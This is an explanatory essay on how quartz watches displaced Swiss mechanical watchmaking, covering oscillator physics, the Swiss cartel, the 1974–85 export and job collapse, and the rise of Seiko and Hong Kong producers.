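# Quartz and Mechanical Watches: How Cheap Accuracy Displaced a Craft, and What Its Survival as Luxury Suggests for Human-Made Goods

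## How mechanical and quartz watches work, and how Switzerland made watches before 1970

A wristwatch tells the time by counting the beats of a part that moves at a steady rate. In a mechanical watch, this part is a small wheel that swings back and forth, powered by a wound spring. In a quartz watch, it is a sliver of crystal that a battery keeps vibrating. Almost every watch was mechanical until the end of 1969, when the Japanese company Seiko began selling the first quartz wristwatch, the Astron. At that time, Switzerland made more watches than any other country. Over the next fifteen years, quartz watches became far cheaper and the Swiss industry lost about two thirds of its jobs. The mechanical watch later came back as a luxury. The episode is unusually good evidence of what happens to a craft when a machine does its job better for less money. The product, the craft and the jobs can fare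 differently, since people may keep buying a product that hardly anyone still makes by the old methods.

### The two mechanisms

Watchmakers call the mechanism inside a watch the movement. A mechanical movement gets its energy from the mainspring, a coiled strip of metal that the owner tightens by winding. As the spring uncoils, it turns a train of gears, which turn the hands. The spring would run down almost at once if nothing held it back, so a small lever called the escapement repeatedly blocks the last wheel in the train and frees it for one step.

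The balance wheel, a weighted wheel on a fine spiral spring, controls when the lever moves. Each time the wheel swings through the middle of its travel, it knocks the lever aside. The gears, driven by the mainspring, then advance one step and give the wheel a push that keeps it swinging. The wheel's frequency is (1/2π)√(k/I), where k is the stiffness of the spiral spring and I is the wheel's moment of inertia, which depends on its mass and how far that mass sits from the axis. The formula does not include the width of the swing, so in theory the frequency stays the same as the mainspring unwinds and the swings get smaller.

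According to the Japan Clock & Watch Association (JCWA) guide *What does the accuracy of a watch mean?*, most balances beat five or six times a second. At five beats a second, a balance should beat 432,000 times a day. If the watch gains five seconds a day, its balance has made 25 extra beats, which is very good accuracy for a few grams of metal on a moving arm.

A quartz watch replaces nearly all of this. Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning that it produces a small electric charge when squeezed and changes shape when a charge is applied. A battery-powered circuit keeps a quartz crystal shaped like a tiny tuning fork vibrating 32,768 times a second. That number is 2 to the fifteenth power, so halving it fifteen times gives one. Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025) describes how fifteen electronic stages in a row do this, each passing on every other pulse it receives. The result is one pulse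 a second, which drives a stepping motor that moves the seconds hand forward by one second.

The frequency is a compromise. The horologist Pipes (2023) explains that a fairly low frequency needs few dividing stages and little power, so one lithium battery can run a watch for ten years or more. Factories can also make millions of these small forks very cheaply.

### Ninety days of drift

According to the investor and essayist Graham (2026) in *The Brand Age*, a good mechanical watch of the 1980s drifted by up to five seconds a day, the cheapest quartz watches by half a second a day, and the best quartz watches by three seconds a year. Suppose each drifts steadily in one direction and nobody resets it.

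| Watch | Drift | Error after 90 days | Error per million seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mechanical | 5 seconds a day | 450 seconds (7 min 30 s) | 58 seconds |
| Cheap quartz | 0.5 seconds a day | 45 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Best quartz | 3 seconds a year | 0.74 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

The first row understates the error of a typical mechanical watch. JCWA puts the usual range at several seconds to several tens of seconds a day, and a watch that is off by twenty seconds a day will be off by half an hour after 90 days. JCWA's figure for an ordinary quartz watch is 20 seconds a month, or about a minute over 90 days.

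In another way, the table exaggerates the error of mechanical watches in everyday use, because nobody leaves a watch alone for three months. Graham points out that the owner of a hand-wound watch sometimes forgets to wind it, finds it stopped and sets it again. If that happens every two weeks, a watch that drifts five seconds a day is only 70 seconds off before the owner resets it, which is rarely enough to make someone miss an appointment. Quartz watches were ten to several hundred times more accurate, but mechanical watches were still accurate enough for nearly everything their owners did. It is hard to see how they could have returned as luxury goods otherwise.

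The larger change was in the price of accuracy. Before quartz, buyers paid more for a more accurate watch of the same size because it took more work to make. Pipes notes that among quartz watches, price may have little to do with accuracy. Works in Progress found wholesale quartz movements listed from $0.60 each.

### Why physics favours the crystal

An oscillator keeps good time if outside forces rarely disturb it. Engineers measure how free it is from disturbance with the quality factor, Q, defined as 2π times the energy the oscillator stores divided by the energy it loses in each cycle. Q is roughly the number of cycles an oscillator completes before its motion dies away if nothing pushes it. Vardi's *Le facteur de qualité en horlogerie mécanique* (2014), a study from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives typical values of 100 to 300 for the balance of a watch and 100,000 to a million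 for a quartz crystal. The American standards agency NIST gives a lower figure for a quartz wristwatch, about 10,000, which is still at least thirty times the Q of a balance.

A balance with a Q of 200 loses 2π/200 of its energy, about 3 per cent, in every cycle, and the escapement has to replace it with a push. The pushes vary as the mainspring weakens and the oil thickens, and each one speeds up or delays the wheel slightly. A crystal with a Q of 100,000 loses only about 0.006 per cent per cycle, so the circuit has to replace very little energy. The nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy derived a formula for the error an escapement introduces. Rewritten in terms of Q, it predicts that raising Q makes a watch more accurate even if the escapement stays the same. Vardi concedes that specialists do not fully understand why Q predicts accuracy so well, but the correlation across clocks and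 watches of every type is very strong.

Watchmakers can raise the Q of a balance, though not by much. In 2012 Cartier enclosed a mechanical movement in a vacuum to get rid of air resistance, which raised Q from 300 to 450. Shocks and changes of position also disturb a quartz crystal less than a balance, and a battery supplies energy more steadily than an unwinding spring.

The weak point of a quartz watch is its sensitivity to temperature. The usual crystal runs fastest at about 28°C, roughly the temperature of a watch on a wrist. It slows down when warmer or colder, in proportion to the square of the temperature difference, so a watch left in a cold drawer loses time. Some makers cancelled most of this error by adding a second crystal and using the circuit to compare the two. Pipes owns an Omega of this kind that stays accurate to two seconds a year, in both summer and winter.

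### Workshops in the Jura

The Swiss industry had not developed to meet this kind of threat. Its production method dated from the end of the seventeenth century, when families in the Jura mountains, along the French border, began making watch parts at home. Some workshops were just a bench in the kitchen, according to the trade magazine Europa Star. Other family workshops, in towns such as Le Locle and La Chaux-de-Fonds, collected the parts, then assembled and adjusted the watches. The trade called this system établissage.

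American factories challenged this system in the 1870s with better and cheaper watches. A few Swiss firms, including Longines and Zenith, responded by building modern factories, but most did not. In *From the Industrial District to the Global Firm*, the economic historian Donzé (2017) counts 663 watch and jewellery factories in 1901, with an average of 37.5 workers each. More people worked at home, over 28,000, than in the factories.

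Most home work in Swiss watchmaking disappeared decades before anyone could buy a quartz watch, and by the middle of the century few home workers remained. When the Swiss government (Conseil fédéral, 1960) asked parliament to reform the industry, it cited a 1955 census that counted 66,272 people in 2,806 firms, plus only 4,959 home workers. The categories in the two counts may not match exactly, but the decline in home work is clear.

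In the same census, some 79 per cent of the firms had twenty workers or fewer, which fits the industry's popular image, but 52 per cent of the people worked in the 126 firms that employed more than a hundred. Concentration also varied with the task. Just 68 firms made movement blanks (the unfinished frame and gears, in French ébauches) and the parts that regulate the rate, and the large ones employed four fifths of the people doing this work. Small family businesses still did much of the auxiliary work on other parts, such as the jewels that serve as bearings. Final assembly was divided between établisseurs, who bought their parts from specialists, and manufactures, which made at least some of their own blanks.

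### The cartel

Many small firms survived partly because the law protected them. After the First World War, some Swiss companies began exporting unassembled movements, which foreign workers put together after the parts had cleared customs. Other Swiss companies saw that this trade was helping to create foreign competitors. In 1928 the trade associations signed agreements restricting it, and in 1934 the federal government gave those agreements legal force.

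The controls were detailed. A company needed a licence to open, grow, move to another town or change its legal form, and it had a quota of workers. A maker of silver cases needed a licence to start making gold ones. According to Donzé's figures, officials approved only 1,160 of the 4,464 applications to found a firm between 1937 and 1959 (about 26 per cent). They approved 541 of 1,373 requests to take up a different line of work, but were much more willing to let firms expand, approving 1,722 of 1,965 requests.

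The aim was at least as much political as economic. The government wanted independent owners spread across the villages, and it feared what a concentrated workforce with strong unions might demand. Fixed prices and almost no competition between suppliers kept many workshops in business, but they also made it harder to adopt the standard designs and assembly lines that American and Japanese firms were adopting after 1945.

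Parliament began to loosen the rules in 1961. Controls on exports of parts and blanks stayed in place until 1965, and the last restrictions ended in 1971. Europa Star attributes the change to an American court case against the cartel. Donzé gives more importance to pressure from inside Switzerland, where firms selling finished watches wanted to modernise and the suppliers of parts resisted. The two accounts are compatible, and either way Swiss companies had only a few years to reorganise before quartz arrived.

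Two large groups stood above the small firms. SSIH, formed in 1930 by the merger of the watch brands Omega and Tissot, became the biggest watch company in the country, though Omega made under 2 per cent of Swiss watches until the 1960s. ASUAG, founded in 1931 with help from the banks and the federal government, was a holding company that bought up nearly all the makers of blanks, balance springs and escapement parts so that it could control who received them. Its subsidiary Ebauches SA, which had 17 affiliated firms, said in an advertisement in Publipress' *L'Europe horlogère* (1970), a trade directory, that one watch in three ran on its products. Yet ASUAG's managers never merged its factories into an efficient whole. The two groups controlled brands and supplies, but neither was a mass producer of the Japanese or American type. In 1983, when both were in deep trouble, their creditors' adviser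 had them combined into what is now Swatch Group.

### What the Swiss sold

The exchange rate made this easier to sustain. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a Swiss franc cost Americans about 23 cents from 1945 until the early 1970s, when it began to climb. Europa Star argues that this artificially low rate let the industry prosper without modern mass production. Any protection it gave was only partial. Swiss output roughly tripled between 1950 and 1970, from about 25 million watches and movements to more than 73 million, but the Swiss share of world production fell from 52 to 42 per cent. Over the same period, Japan increased its share from 1.5 to 13.5 per cent by making mechanical watches.

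Most of those 73 million pieces were too cheap to have been made by craftsmen working by hand. In 1959 Switzerland exported 37.3 million watches and movements, more than 95 per cent of what it made, at an average price of 27.67 francs, or about $6.30. At that average, no more than one piece in eleven can have sold for 300 francs or above, even if all the others had been free. As late as 1980 the average mechanical watch or movement sold for 51 francs, compared with 90 for the average quartz one.

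Many of these were cheap goods. The simplest, known as Roskopf or pin-lever watches, used plain metal pins in the escapement where better watches had jewels. Their makers were numerous enough to have their own association, which is shown beside ASUAG in a chart of the industry in Publipress' *Indicateur Davoine* (1970). Lachat (2013), in *Ouvrières, ménagères, mères*, a history of women in the trade from 1870 to 1970, finds that Swiss watchmaking relied heavily on women, often married with children, and that local elites preferred them to work in factories rather than at home.

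The industry still relied on real skill. According to Pasquier (2005), well into the 1950s the technical offices that designed new models employed no university-trained engineers, only watchmakers and mechanics trained in the trade. The Conseil fédéral reported that handwork still played an important part in final assembly, which employed some 27,000 people in 1955, because mechanisation had made little headway there. Assembling a six-dollar watch from factory-made parts was certainly handwork, but it is doubtful that it was a craft in the sense that luxury advertising later gave the word. A large part of the employment that Switzerland was about to lose was work of this kind.

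## The collapse of Swiss mass-market watchmaking, 1974 to 1985

Switzerland exported more watches in 1974 than ever before. Exports fell by about a fifth in 1975 and were still falling in the early 1980s. People now call this collapse the quartz crisis, but historians disagree about how much of it quartz caused. Other crafts that face better machines have more reason to worry if quartz was the main cause than if an expensive currency and outdated factories were.

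### How much the industry lost

Sources give very different figures for the collapse, mostly because they count different things. Donzé (2014), in *The Watchmaking Crisis of 1975–1985*, uses Swiss trade statistics that combine watches and loose movements, which show exports falling from 84.4 million pieces in 1974 to an average of 31.3 million a year in 1982–84. Maurer (1985), in *Technological Retardation*, gives 59.0 million for 1974 and 28.5 million for 1980, probably because he left out loose movements.

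Works in Progress' *The survival of Swiss watches* reports output instead of exports, with 96 million watches in 1974 and 45 million in 1983. Switzerland exported nearly all the watches it made, so output should be only slightly higher than exports. Yet 45 million is far above the roughly 31 million exported in a typical year at that time. The two series can't be measuring quite the same thing, and the trade statistics are safer to rely on.

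Job counts also vary by source. *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market* (Donzé, 2011) uses the employers' association's figures, which fall from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Maurer's figures come from official yearbooks and start much lower. *Trade Competition and Migration* (Twinam, 2022), a study of the watchmaking towns, attributes such gaps to how fully each source covers part-time and home workers.

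| What the figure counts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches produced | 96 million (1974) | 45 million (1983) | −53% |
| Watches and movements exported | 84.4 million (1974) | 31.3 million a year (1982–84) | −63% |
| Watches exported, probably without loose movements | 59.0 million (1974) | 28.5 million (1980) | −52% |
| Firms | 1,618 (1970) | 634 (1985) | −61% |
| Jobs, employers' association | 89,000 (1970) | 33,000 (1985) | −63% |
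| Jobs, official yearbooks | 64,594 (1974) | 41,343 (1980) | −36% |

Part of this decline came before the crisis. A quarter of the 2,167 firms that Donzé counts in 1960 disappeared during the boom of that decade, while parliament was dismantling the cartel. Employment peaked in 1970, four years before exports, so companies were already selling more watches with fewer people. New firms also kept appearing. Europa Star found twice as many Swiss companies exhibiting at the Basel watch fair in 1980 as in 1960.

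But once the crisis began, jobs disappeared quickly. By Maurer's figures, about 12,000 people, nearly a fifth of the workforce, lost their jobs within a year of 1974. By 1980 the industry employed fewer than 47,000 people on the wider count, so about three quarters of the jobs lost between 1970 and 1985 had already gone.

Revenue held up much better than volume. Maurer puts the value of watch exports at 3.70 billion francs in 1974, 3.07 billion in 1976 and 3.55 billion in 1980. Switzerland was selling half as many watches for almost as many francs, though inflation had made each franc worth less. Either the remaining watches had become far more expensive, or the ones that disappeared were mostly cheap. The accounts of SSIH, Omega's owner, help show which explanation is right.

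### SSIH and Omega

SSIH sold 12.4 million watches in 1974 and 1.9 million in 1982. Over the same period, according to Donzé, its revenue fell from CHF 733 million to CHF 537 million and its staff from 7,300 to 3,400. Volume fell by 85 per cent but revenue by only 27 per cent, so revenue per watch rose from CHF 59 to CHF 283.

A very large part of the rise in average price could have come from SSIH dropping its cheapest lines rather than learning to sell expensive watches. In the 1960s and early 1970s it had expanded into cheap mechanical watches, partly through a subsidiary called Economic Swiss Time, and these could not compete on the world market. Donzé's figures for Omega imply that the brand made about 1.7 million watches in 1970, so most of the 12.4 million that SSIH sold in 1974 must have carried other names. If 1.9 million of those were good watches sold at 283 francs each, the other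 10.5 million would have brought in only 196 million francs, or about 19 francs apiece. That is an extreme case, because inflation and costly quartz models later raised the price of the better watches too.

Donzé puts SSIH's sales at CHF 815 million for 1979, more than in 1974. If the figures are comparable, the group lost a third of its revenue in the three years to 1982, when the world economy was in recession and it had few cheap watches left to drop.

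Omega, the best-known name in the group, made two expensive mistakes. The first was to bet on accuracy. Graham describes how Omega responded to improving Japanese watches by trying to make even more accurate ones. In 1968 it introduced a mechanical movement that ran at a 45 per cent higher frequency, which should have improved its timekeeping, but the movement was so fragile that it ruined Omega's reputation for reliability. Omega also adopted quartz early and tried to build a better quartz watch. In 1972 SSIH's managers wrote in Europa Star that Omega had sold more quartz watches than all its competitors combined. But buyers could increasingly get accurate watches from any maker, so they chose on price, and a small further gain in accuracy was no longer worth much.

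The other mistake was making too many models. Works in Progress reports that Omega had roughly 2,000 by 1980, and attributes this to Omega's attempt to pursue mechanical and quartz watches at once. Even if every watch SSIH sold in 1982 had been an Omega, that would have averaged about 950 of each model, too few for any factory to save much through automation.

By then SSIH depended on its banks. Switzerland's three largest banks formed a committee to restructure it in 1980, and a former director of one of them became its chairman the next year. ASUAG, the holding company that controlled the supply of movements, was also in trouble. In 1971, a few years before sales collapsed, it had set up a group of watch brands, including Longines and Rado, relying increasingly on outside capital. Together the two groups employed about half the industry's workers in 1979. The banks put more than CHF 900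 million into them between 1981 and 1983, when a merger rescued both.

### The franc

People in the trade often blamed the rising franc. Europa Star records that the dollar, worth 4.375 francs under Bretton Woods, fell to 2.5 francs in 1975 and to 1.5 francs in October 1978.

If a Swiss factory needed 100 francs for a watch, an American importer would have paid $22.86 at the old rate, $40 in 1975 and $66.67 in October 1978. If the factory had kept the price at $22.86 to avoid losing the customer, it would have received only 34 francs in 1978. Before the crisis the United States bought 36 per cent of Swiss watch exports, according to Twinam. The Japanese yen also rose against the dollar, but by less, so exchange rates alone gave Seiko and other Japanese makers a price advantage over the Swiss.

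The franc later fell back. *Perceptions during the Swiss Crisis*, by the watch-history blogger chmandaue, lists its dollar value at intervals through the crisis, which can usefully be compared with exports in the same or the following year.

| Period | Dollar price of a 100-franc watch | Watches and movements exported |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $23 | 71.4 million |
| 1973–74 | $31 | 84.4 million |
| 1979–80 | $62.50 | 47.1 million |
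| 1983 | $45 | about 31 million |

Exports did not follow the exchange rate closely. A Swiss watch became about a third more expensive in dollars between 1970 and 1973, yet exports rose to their record in 1974. Exports fell by another third between 1979 and 1983, even though the watch became 28 per cent cheaper. This later fall is weaker evidence against the currency explanation than it seems, because a factory that closed in 1978 could not reopen just because the franc had weakened, and the recession of the early 1980s cut demand everywhere. Still, if the exchange rate had been the main problem, exports would probably have recovered at least a little.

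Watches suffered much more than other Swiss goods, even though chemical and machinery companies had to sell at the same exchange rate. Maurer calculates that watches made up 15.5 per cent of Swiss exports in 1960, 10.5 per cent in 1974 and 7.2 per cent in 1980. More than half of that decline came before the crisis, much of it while the franc was still cheap. The franc's rise probably explains much of the speed of the collapse in the late 1970s, but watchmaking must also have had some weakness that other exporters didn't share.

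### The factories

Donzé argues that the Swiss industry's weakness was its production system, and that it lost its competitiveness more to a cheaper or better way of making watches than to a new product. chmandaue summarises his evidence as follows. The big drop in exports came in 1975, when Japan's rise still rested largely on mechanical watches. Suwa Seikosha, one manufacturer in the Seiko group, had made 14 million mechanical watches in 1970, equal to a fifth of Swiss production. Japan went on making more mechanical than quartz watches until 1979, when it produced 25 to 30 million of each. Even in 1980, quartz made up only about 20 per cent of the pieces Switzerland exported. So in the worst years for Swiss jobs, many of the watches that replaced Swiss mechanical ones were also mechanical, but came from more efficient factories. By 1978 the United States was importing more watches by value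 from Japan than from Switzerland.

Swiss companies knew how to mass-produce watches, but Donzé argues that all except Rolex used these methods only for cheap ones. A single company might mass-produce its cheap watches and make its good ones by other methods. Japanese companies mass-produced good mechanical watches and sold them at moderate prices, which left the Swiss middle market badly exposed to competition.

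Why didn't the larger Swiss firms modernise sooner? Maurer offers a model in which standing still was the sensible choice for each firm. A company can keep its old technology or invest in a better one that its competitors can also get. Let A be the extra profit it earns while it is ahead, and B the ordinary profit it earns once everyone has caught up. Let C be its profit while it lags behind competitors who moved first, and D its profit if nobody ever moves. If the competitors move with probability q, investing is worth A + B, and waiting is worth q(C + B) + (1 − q)D. The company gains by investing only if

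A − qC > (1 − q)(D − B)

Swiss watch companies had little to gain from innovating first, because no lead would have lasted long. They funded research jointly and bought their machines from outside suppliers, who needed to sell any new machine to the whole industry. They were also comfortable without innovating, because the cartel restricted competition. So each company could reasonably wait, and the industry as a whole fell behind. Maurer doesn't estimate the size of these incentives, so the model only shows how a stalemate could arise, though it fits an industry that had operated under licences and fixed prices since the 1930s.

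Cheap foreign labour made it easier for Swiss watch companies to delay replacing workers with machines as they expanded. Foreigners rose from 3 per cent of the industry's employees in 1955 to 20 per cent in 1965, and wage demands stayed modest.

The Swiss watch trade seems to have misread the crisis. chmandaue went through Swiss trade magazines from 1973 to 1983 and found many articles about electronic watches and the exchange rate, but very few that said foreign competitors were more efficient. SSIH announced in 1974 that it had become "a real electronics company". For much of the crisis, Swiss companies hoped their quartz research would restore their lead, and they neglected their factories.

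Europa Star agrees that the industry's structure was at fault. It notes that the phrase "quartz crisis" did not appear in its pages until 1993, and suggests that luxury brands later found quartz convenient to blame. This may explain why the name caught on, but the idea dates back to at least December 1983, when The New York Review of Books described the Swiss industry as having met every earlier challenge but failed to meet that of quartz.

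### Quartz

The small share of quartz in Swiss exports, which Donzé cites, is weaker evidence than it first appears because it reflects what Switzerland was making rather than what it was competing against. Even if foreign quartz watches had been wiping out Swiss mechanical ones, Swiss exports would still have been mostly mechanical. His figure for Japan is much better evidence, but it leaves out American and Hong Kong companies. Digital quartz watches from American electronics firms were at the height of fashion in 1975. In Hong Kong, which made both mechanical and quartz watches, employment in the industry grew from about 10,000 in 1970 to almost 50,000 in 1980.

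Even so, quartz is hard to blame for the first losses because it was still expensive. In 1973 Ebauches SA, the main Swiss maker of movements, published a comparison in which a quartz movement with hands cost 3.6 to 4.5 times as much as a medium-quality self-winding mechanical one. At such prices, quartz could take customers from expensive watches but could not undercut ordinary ones. Six or seven years later, according to Twinam, a reliable quartz watch cost a small fraction of what it cost to make a good mechanical one.

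The best evidence that quartz caused the collapse is the change in Swiss exports between 1980 and 1985. Donzé's figures for the quartz and mechanical shares imply that exports of mechanical watches and movements fell by 81 per cent, from 37.4 million to 7.2 million, while quartz exports tripled from 9.7 million to 30.2 million. The franc was weaker for most of this period than it had been in 1979, so the exchange rate cannot explain the switch. Revenue from mechanical exports fell by only about 18 per cent, so the mechanical watches that disappeared were the cheap ones. Donzé writes that companies founded in the 1960s that made cheap mechanical watches could not compete with quartz in the 1980s. Of 79 watch companies that opened during the 1960s and were operating in 1970, only 18 lasted until 1990.

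Even the most efficient foreign makers of cheap mechanical watches moved to quartz, which suggests that better factories would not have saved the Swiss versions for long. The American company Timex mass-produced mechanical watches in modern factories and held the bottom of the market with them until the late 1970s, when cheaper quartz watches replaced them. Japanese manufacturers, who had the production system that Donzé says the Swiss lacked, also switched to quartz. Better factories might still have saved the Swiss companies by letting them make quartz watches at a competitive price.

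Donzé therefore seems right about the 1970s. About 70 per cent of the fall in exports came before the end of 1980, when most Swiss and much Japanese production was still mechanical. Inefficient factories and an expensive franc explain that part of the fall better than quartz does. Quartz then destroyed what was left of the mass market for mechanical watches, and would have done so at any exchange rate. Twinam calls quartz the most important factor in the whole decline, but his study measures how the collapse affected the towns and does not compare its causes. Graham's description of three disasters that struck at about the same time fits the evidence better, though quartz did most of its damage last.

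The jobs would have been hard to save on any of these accounts. Switzerland exported about 800 watches and movements per worker in 1970 and about 1,130 in 1985. At the 1985 rate, exporting as many as in 1970 would have taken 63,000 people instead of 89,000, so nearly half of the lost jobs would have disappeared even if exports had not fallen. This calculation is rough, since a quartz watch and a mechanical one need different amounts of work. But the automation that Donzé thinks the industry needed would also have cut jobs.

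### The workers and their towns

Twinam identified 90 municipalities that made watches on a substantial scale before the crisis and followed their populations through the census. Between 1970 and 1980, these municipalities lost almost 150,000 residents, while the rest of Switzerland gained almost 250,000. The watch crisis may not explain the whole loss, which is more than three times the number of watch jobs lost in the decade. The 90 municipalities also include Geneva and other cities that people may have left for different reasons.

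Twinam's comparison of growth rates is more reliable, because a few cities cannot dominate it. After allowing for differences in size, each town's usual growth and trends in its canton, he finds that watchmaking towns grew about 12 per cent less than other towns in the 1970s, 9 per cent less in the 1980s and 6 per cent less in the 1990s. Before 1970 they had generally grown slightly faster. Nearby places that made no watches did not decline in the same way, so remoteness or a weak regional economy is unlikely to explain the slower growth.

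Some of these towns had little other work. In the district of Courtelary in the Jura, 56 per cent of working people were in watchmaking in 1970. In the canton of Neuchâtel, the share fell from 24 per cent before the crisis to 11 per cent in 1990. Men who kept their jobs got no real rise in pay between 1970 and 1983. Their average hourly wage in watches and jewellery rose by 87 per cent, while Swiss prices rose by 88 per cent. Across all industries, men's wages rose by 132 per cent, a real gain of about 23 per cent.

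Foreign workers were the first to lose jobs. Maurer counts 21,376 of them in the industry in 1974 and 12,423 two years later. They had held a third of the jobs but accounted for more than half of the cuts. During the recession the Swiss government restricted temporary foreign workers, partly to limit unemployment among the Swiss. The number of women in the industry also fell, from 37,501 in 1965 to 27,683 in 1975, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total decline in the workforce over that decade. Maurer dates most of the fall in women's employment to the crisis.

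Home workers fared worst. Their numbers had recovered during the boom, to about 15 per cent of the workforce in 1970 by one estimate, but then fell by 79 per cent in ten years. The number of industrial workers fell by 49 per cent and that of managers by 18 per cent. Twinam links the difference to surviving brands buying standard movements from a central supplier and concentrating on marketing.

Many of the people affected moved away, whereas studies of workers hit by foreign competition in the United States, Norway, Spain and Brazil found that few did. Twinam suggests that the Swiss were more willing to move because the towns had few other employers and because almost 80 per cent of watch workers did not own their homes. The population effect in the watchmaking cantons was more than twice as large among people under 35 as among older people, and close to zero among homeowners. Factory employment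 in these cantons fell sharply, with little sign that workers had moved into other kinds of jobs nearby. However, the census samples do not follow individuals, so they cannot show what displaced watchmakers did next or whether their new jobs used any of their old skills.

### Landes's forecast

The economic historian David Landes published *Revolution in Time*, a history of clocks and watches, in 1983, when the Swiss industry was near its lowest point. He wrote that the quartz watch was more precise and cheaper, and was "bound to win out". The economics website Econlib compares his last chapter to an obituary for Swiss watchmaking. Landes knew that a dying industry can produce some of its most interesting work at the end, but he expected companies such as Casio, Seiko and Timex to dominate the market.

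He was right about the watch as an instrument. By 1985 four out of five watches and movements that Switzerland exported were quartz, and by 1990 nine out of ten were. Switzerland had almost stopped making the cheap mechanical watches that had provided most of the old industry's volume, and the tens of thousands of jobs lost with them did not return.

Econlib gives much of the credit for proving the forecast wrong to the Swatch, a cheap plastic watch that a Swiss company launched the same year. But the original Swatch was quartz, so although its success showed that Landes had written off Swiss companies too soon, it was no evidence either way about whether people would keep buying mechanical watches.

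In 1985, mechanical watches made up only 19 per cent of Swiss watch exports by volume but 43 per cent by value. The average mechanical watch sold for 216 francs and the average quartz watch for 68, whereas in 1980 the mechanical one had been cheaper. Part of the change came from the disappearance of the cheapest mechanical watches, which raised the average without anyone paying more. Even so, several million mechanical watches a year still sold for an average of three times the price of more accurate quartz ones, and a few Swiss companies had begun to sell them as luxuries.

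## Seiko and Swatch: what became of the makers of cheap quartz watches

Seiko sold the first quartz wristwatch and was soon making quartz watches by the million. It prospered for about fifteen years. After that, buyers got most of the benefit of cheap accuracy, and much of the business of making watches moved to Hong Kong and China. The Swiss group that made the Swatch prospered for longer, though the Swatch was only part of the reason.

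### From $1,250 to $30

Seiko's Astron went on sale on Christmas Day 1969 for 450,000 yen (about $1,250), roughly the price of the original Toyota Corolla, according to Works in Progress. Donzé (2019), in *Dynamics of Innovation in the Electronic Watch Industry*, regards the launch as largely a publicity operation. Longines had shown the press a quartz watch that August, and the head of the Seiko group ordered his engineers to get theirs into the shops first. The group made so few quartz watches that they did not appear in its production statistics until 1971, when the figure was only 3,000.

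By then Seiko had a better model at 135,000 yen, 70 per cent less than the Astron. Its quartz output rose from 1.7 million in 1975 to 25.5 million in 1980. Donzé's *The Changing Comparative Advantages of the Hong Kong Watch Industry, 1950–2010* puts the average cost of making a quartz watch in Japan at 51,921 yen in 1973 and 5,773 yen in 1980, a fall of about 27 per cent a year despite high inflation. Seiko's retail prices fell to 2 or 3 per cent of the Astron's, or $25 to $38. These must be the prices of its cheapest models, since the average Japanese quartz watch still cost about $25 to make.

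Several improvements contributed to the fall, and each made it easier for other companies to sell an equally accurate watch. Better circuits and crystals cut the power a Seiko movement used from about 30 microwatts to about 3 by 1979. A battery of the same size could then last ten times as long, or a much smaller one could last just as long. Seiko also thinned its movements from over five millimetres to less than one. A thin movement fits almost any case, so a company that knew only how to make cases could sell an accurate watch if it could buy the movement.

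The hardest part of a quartz watch for a watchmaker to make was the chip that divides the crystal's vibrations. Seiko's engineers tried several times to develop one, then turned to the Californian company Intersil. In 1969 Seiko secured the right to use Intersil's technology in its own plants, but throughout the 1970s it still bought about half of its electronic components from outside companies such as Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba. Electronics companies could sell chips to any watchmaker.

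Seiko also automated assembly. In 1968 the Japanese government gave the company's two watch manufacturers 334 million yen for this work. They invested 2.5 billion yen in a system that could assemble more than 100,000 watches a month, first mechanical ones and later quartz. Skilled adjustment had been part of what made a good mechanical watch expensive, and a quartz watch from an automated line hardly needed it.

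Seiko then licensed its main quartz patents to competitors, hoping to set a world standard. Citizen and Casio both launched their first quartz watches in 1974. Licensing probably helped quartz spread faster, but Seiko also gave up a legal way to keep accurate watches scarce. By the end of the decade, buyers could get much the same accuracy from dozens of companies and had little reason to pay Seiko extra for it.

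Seiko tried to stay ahead by adding functions. It sold digital watches with alarms, stopwatches and calculators by 1977, and one with a television in 1983. These features gave it only a short lead, because other electronics companies could build them too.

### Longines had the same idea

Longines shows that inventing a quartz watch was of little use without the means to manufacture it. It presented a quartz pocket watch in 1965 and its wristwatch, the Ultra-Quartz, four months before the Astron went on sale. But its research unit was separate from its workshops, and it relied on a small engineering company, Bernard Golay, for the electronics. When a Longines engineer took charge of production in 1970, he found that nobody had designed the watch for factory production, and that the movement, the crystal's frequency and the chip all needed more work.

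Longines made a first batch of 200 in August 1971, and many buyers returned theirs because of defects. Golay went bankrupt in 1975. Longines did not convert its workshops to quartz until 1977 and 1978, but by 1981 quartz made up over 70 per cent of its production. The Seiko group had reached the same share only a year earlier.

Longines made fewer than 250,000 quartz watches in 1980, about one for every hundred that Seiko made. Donzé argues that Longines was a family company without the money or the wish to rebuild itself around mass production, while Seiko's engineers designed each watch together with the line that would make it. He rejects the usual explanation that the Swiss were too conservative to see the value of quartz. Longines later became part of the group that now owns Swatch. It stopped making its own movements in the 1980s and concentrated on marketing and sales, and by 2006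 the brand was bringing in about 380 million francs a year.

### Hong Kong and China

Hong Kong had been making watch cases and assembling foreign movements since the 1960s, but its companies depended on the Swiss, Americans and Japanese for the part that kept time. Once chips and displays were on the open market, they no longer needed a watchmaker. By 1976, one year after it started making quartz watches, Hong Kong was producing 4 million a year, second only to Japan with 7.3 million. By 1978, several local companies founded since 1974 were each assembling over a million watches a year, using components from suppliers such as NEC, Intersil and Siemens. Most of these suppliers sold no watches of their own, so they had nothing to lose by helping newcomers.

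The number of watch and clock companies in Hong Kong rose from 229 in 1970 to 1,805 in 1985, when they averaged only about twenty workers each. With so many small competitors using standard parts, the companies could not keep their prices up for long. Employment in the industry fell from 49,454 in 1980 to 27,154 in 1990, although exports of locally made watches and clocks nearly doubled in value.

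Watchmaking jobs had moved to Hong Kong in the 1970s, but from the late 1980s companies there moved production across the border to Guangdong, where labour was cheaper, and kept design and marketing at home. By 2000 more than 90 per cent of the watches and clocks that Hong Kong exported were made elsewhere, mostly in mainland China.

### Who kept the gains

The Seiko group made 35.9 million watches in 1980 and 125.4 million in 1990, about three and a half times as many. Over the same period, the dollar value of all Japanese watch and clock exports rose by only 37 per cent. Most of what the industry saved by making watches more cheaply must have gone to buyers through lower prices.

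| Watch and clock exports, $ million | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 44 | 1,604 | 3,839 | 5,614 | 7,417 |
| Japan | 116 | 1,613 | 2,208 | 1,386 | 1,084 |
| Switzerland | 610 | 2,121 | 4,883 | 6,098 | 16,200 |

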